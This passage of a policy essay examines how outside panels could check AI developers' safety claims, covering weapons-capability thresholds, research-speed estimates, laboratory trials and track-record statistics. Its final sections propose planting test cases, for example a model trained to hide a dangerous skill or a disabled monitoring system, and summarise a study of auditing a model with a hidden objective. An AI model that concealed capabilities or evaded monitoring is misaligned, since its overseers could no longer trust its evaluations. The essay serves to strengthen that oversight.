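On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a stronger body: an international organisation to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. It would also keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it (Reuters, in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). The signatories want developers to keep such models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

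A register of incidents would help any referee, because a company that called an incident an outlier would have to explain how it differed from the others on the list. But the proposed organisation would write rules and collect reports, and somebody else would still have to check whether a developer's claims were true.

The letter also shows how much eminent scientists disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign it and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to poor engineering. The two sides may be closer than this suggests. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They differ more about which problems would remain after better engineering.

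Bengio signed the letter three weeks after his panel published a brief that made no recommendations. Scientists are entitled to campaign, and his signature does not make the brief wrong. But a developer that disliked the panel's next finding could point out that its co-chair wants stricter rules, just as critics of the American Physical Society's laser weapons study could point to its council's policy statement. A body that wants to judge developers' claims might need to ask its leaders to stay out of such campaigns while they serve.

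### Bommasani's case for NeurIPS

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, would give a larger role to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the leading AI research conference. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a scientific consensus, or general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence. He wrote, before the UN panel existed, that the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well but that nobody had an established way to form a consensus on AI policy.

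NeurIPS could bring the necessary people together. More than 16,000 attended in 2024, from many countries and branches of AI, and policymakers would recognise its name. Bommasani thinks the international AI summits are too political for this work. As evidence, he notes that Vice President Kamala Harris focused on the full range of AI's risks at the 2023 summit, while her successor, JD Vance, said in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

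He suggests starting with cheap trials. A standing group could work on disputed questions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. NeurIPS could also invite papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys before and after to see how far researchers agree. He borrows practices from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, record dissent, and use a fixed scale of terms to express likelihood.

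His two examples of suitable questions are which tests of AI models are valid and what should trigger a legal duty. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which methods those are. NeurIPS would be setting the standard for later rulings on companies' models, which might be more valuable than making the rulings itself. Ritchie and Astin fell out over AD-X2 partly because they had not written down how to run the test, and Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak.

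### Employers, disagreement and delay

Bommasani concedes that the AI industry supplies many of NeurIPS's attendees, some of its leaders and much of its money, but he thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That comparison is not very reassuring, because a reviewer at Google can pass a Google paper to someone else, while a decision about which safety tests count would affect every developer at once. Morse and colleagues propose stricter rules for the UN panel. They would keep people with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, and allow at most three members with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. Such a group could hear from people who have built frontier models without letting them outvote the rest.

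Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that opponents can often agree on how to measure something even when they expect different results. He is probably right about measurement. But he also acknowledges the criticism that the climate panel's search for consensus favours likely outcomes and plays down extreme ones. The most important safety claims about AI concern extreme outcomes, which are also what experts disagree about most.

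Scientific bodies are also slow. The climate panel has produced six full assessments in 37 years, and the first International AI Safety Report took more than a hundred people many months. NeurIPS meets once a year. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report will inform a conference in May 2027. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A testing standard might stay useful for a year or two, but a verdict on one model would often arrive after the model had been replaced.

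None of these bodies has inside access. Companies that do let evaluators in may restrict how the evaluators use what they learn. In October Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking such limits, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish article about the scientists' letter. Governments can also block access. CNA reports that the Trump administration had been blocking American companies from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models, and lifted the block on 11 October. The block may be why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch. A government could block an international scientific panel at least as easily.

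How much these objections matter depends on the claim. Two claims that Anthropic made about Opus 5.5 would need quite different panels.

### The claim about novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model has "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities, which are levels in Anthropic's own safety policy. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, explains the levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

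Anthropic's argument for Opus 5.5 depends on its judgement of Mythos 5.1, the earlier model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in its tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A panel would have to check whether Opus 5.5 shares those weaknesses and whether they justified clearing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and any mistake in it would carry over to its judgement of Opus 5.5.

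The second question is harder. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly. A real weapons programme would also have some experts. If the model is weak at planning experiments but strong at everything else, one good experimentalist could make up for the weakness. The model would then fail Anthropic's test of whether it can replace rare experts, but would still let a small team do the work of a large one.

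The panel would also need to know which rule it was applying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. There may have been good reasons for the changes, but a referee should write down the threshold before it looks at the evidence. Otherwise, a company could pass by changing the threshold.

### The claim about research speed

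Opus 5.5's system card also reports that, by Anthropic's own measures, there was no lasting period in which AI made the company's research progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic says outside testing produced consistent findings.

Over ten business days, METR (2026) ran Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a limited version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It considered whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so. But METR called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that it "was not meant to verify" whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

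Tests like these measure what a model can do, while the claim is about what happened inside a company. To check it, a panel would have to estimate how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI:

AI-attributable acceleration = actual pace ÷ pace without AI

Suppose research now moves twice as fast as before, and that extra staff and computing power alone would have made it 1.3 times as fast. AI's contribution is then 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5 times, which is below the threshold. METR's later study of Anthropic allowed for a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If extra staff and computing power again accounted for 1.3 times, AI's contribution could be anywhere from nothing to 2.3 times. This helps to explain how Anthropic could deny in September that it had crossed the threshold, while Ajeya Cotra, after reading METR's study, could think the company seemed to have crossed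 it.

Asking Anthropic's researchers how much AI helps them would not settle the matter. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

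### What each panel would need

The table lists what a panel would need to judge each claim. The times are rough estimates.

| | Below the novel-weapons threshold | No sustained doubling of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Full results of the biology and chemistry tests, the weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying, and a trial of experts with and without the model | At least a year of data on research progress, staff and computing power, and a trial in which staff do some tasks without AI |
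| Skills | Virology, toxicology, defence against weapons, statistics, and getting the best out of AI models | Training frontier models, measuring productivity, statistics |
| Access | The model without its biological safeguards, test transcripts, a secure site and security clearances | Unreleased models, internal projects, records of how staff use AI, and interviews |
| Time | One or two months for the records, six months to a year for a trial | Two or three months for the records, three to six months for a trial |

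A scientific society is much better placed to judge the claim about weapons than the one about research speed. The National Academies have many distinguished biologists and chemists among their members, few of whom work for AI developers, and have long done secret work for the government. They would still need outside help from people skilled at drawing out a model's abilities. Most people who know how to measure progress at a frontier developer work for one, so a panel on research speed would have to rely on former employees or on evaluators such as METR.

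In both cases, a panel could reach a useful verdict from the records alone. It could find that Anthropic's evidence does not support its conclusion, as METR did with the company's report on automated research in May. Determining whether the conclusion is true would usually take a trial.

### What a laboratory trial can show

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. They randomly chose who could use AI models and who had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

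The study leaves open whether AI made a difference. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered these people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

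A clearer answer would require a much larger trial. Researchers would need about 700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6 to 12 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Each participant would need weeks of bench space, materials and supervision.

The delay matters as much as the cost. The researchers published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. By the time Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the trial was more than a year old. No comparable laboratory trial has tested a 2026 model.

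Even a new trial of the same design would provide little evidence about CB-2, because it would test whether beginners can follow known methods. For CB-2, researchers would have to recruit scarce experts and give them harmless research problems that resemble weapons development, because asking them to design a weapon would be unethical. Recruiting 700 such experts would be impossible, so a panel might have to rely on detailed judgements of the work of 20 or 30, which would make its verdict less certain.

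### How many verdicts make a track record

If outsiders cannot follow the evidence, they may look at how often the panel has been right before. Goldman thought this might be the best guide a layperson has. But a simple count of correct verdicts can be very misleading.

If 95 of every 100 claims developers make are true, a panel that approves everything is right 95 percent of the time but catches no false claims. A more careful panel might approve 86 of the 95 true claims and catch four of the five false ones. It would be right only 90 percent of the time, and developers could correctly complain that nine of its 13 rejections were mistakes. But the careful panel is the only one worth having if missing a false claim about novel weapons is far worse than delaying nine harmless products. A track record should therefore give the share of true claims that a panel approved and the share of false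 claims that it caught, instead of one overall score.

It also takes a fair number of verdicts to tell a good panel from a mediocre one. Suppose outsiders want to know whether a panel is right 90 percent of the time or only 70 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of crediting a 70 percent panel with doing better, and want an 80 percent chance of recognising a 90 percent panel. The usual approximation for the number of verdicts is

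n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.7 and p₁ is 0.9. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. This gives (0.754 + 0.252)² ÷ 0.04, or about 25.3, so the panel would need 26 verdicts that later evidence has confirmed or refuted. An exact calculation raises the number slightly to 28, of which the panel must get at least 24 right.

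To tell whether a panel catches 90 percent of false claims or only 70 percent, outsiders would need 26 claims that turned out to be false. If one claim in 20 is false, the panel would have to judge about 520 claims. At 50 a year, that would take more than ten years, even if every claim were eventually resolved.

The verdicts also need to be reasonably independent of one another. Anthropic concluded in July that Claude Opus 5 was below its thresholds for novel weapons and for research acceleration, and concluded the same about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. A panel that agreed each time would have issued six verdicts, but because the models are similar and the arguments overlap, it might have been right or wrong about all three models for the same reason.

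### Why safety verdicts seldom resolve

Many safety claims can be disproved but not confirmed. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If a panel called the safeguards sound and someone found such a jailbreak next month, the panel would have been wrong. A lack of reports wouldn't prove the panel right, especially since someone may have found a jailbreak and not disclosed it.

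Claims about catastrophes are worse in this respect, because even poor safety practices would usually not lead to one. Suppose a company puts the risk at 1 percent a year and a panel puts it at 10 percent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99 percent if the company is right and 90 percent if the panel is right, so such a year shifts the odds towards the company by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who started at even odds would need more than 31 such years to reach 20 to 1, and no AI model will stay in use that long.

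Developers often state risks in words, which makes their claims harder to judge. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" for Opus 5 in July and as "low" for Mythos 5.1 in September, citing its increased uncertainty after the recent incidents. The change was candid, but nobody can score either rating against events. Tying such words to ranges of probability, as the climate panel does, would at least let a referee say how far it disagreed with a company.

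Some safety verdicts will be confirmed or refuted without a disaster. Later models may make it easier to see what an older model could do, if the developer keeps a working copy of it. Another year of data could make it clearer whether the claim about research speed is right. But a panel that waited for events to test its verdicts would have very little track record for the first several years.

### Planting cases with known answers

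A body could build a record faster by judging test claims that the organisers already know to be true or false. To create false claims, the organisers could, for example, train a model to hide a dangerous skill, or switch off part of a monitoring system and leave the paperwork unchanged. With 26 false claims and 26 true ones, they could estimate how often the body catches false claims and how often it rejects true ones. If the body had four teams and each spent two weeks on a claim, it could finish in about six months.

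*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal parameters and its training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, but the result suggests that planted cases could also show how much access a panel needs, which would give the panel better grounds for demanding access from developers.

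The organisers could learn about the panels' reliability, even without knowing the answers, by giving the same claims to two panels. NeurIPS tested its peer review this way in 2014, when it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If two panels disagreed that often about whether factual claims were true, at least one would be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate would be at least an eighth. Agreement would be less informative, since both panels might make the same mistake.

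Planted cases can include only the kinds of deception the organisers have thought of, and a panel that learned to spot those might still miss what a real company or model would do. A panel that knew half its cases were false would also be more suspicious than usual. The organisers could reduce this problem by slipping a few planted cases into the panel's ordinary work, as gravitational-wave physicists did with fake signals. They would need a developer's help to make those cases convincing, and that developer would then know what the panel had been tested on.
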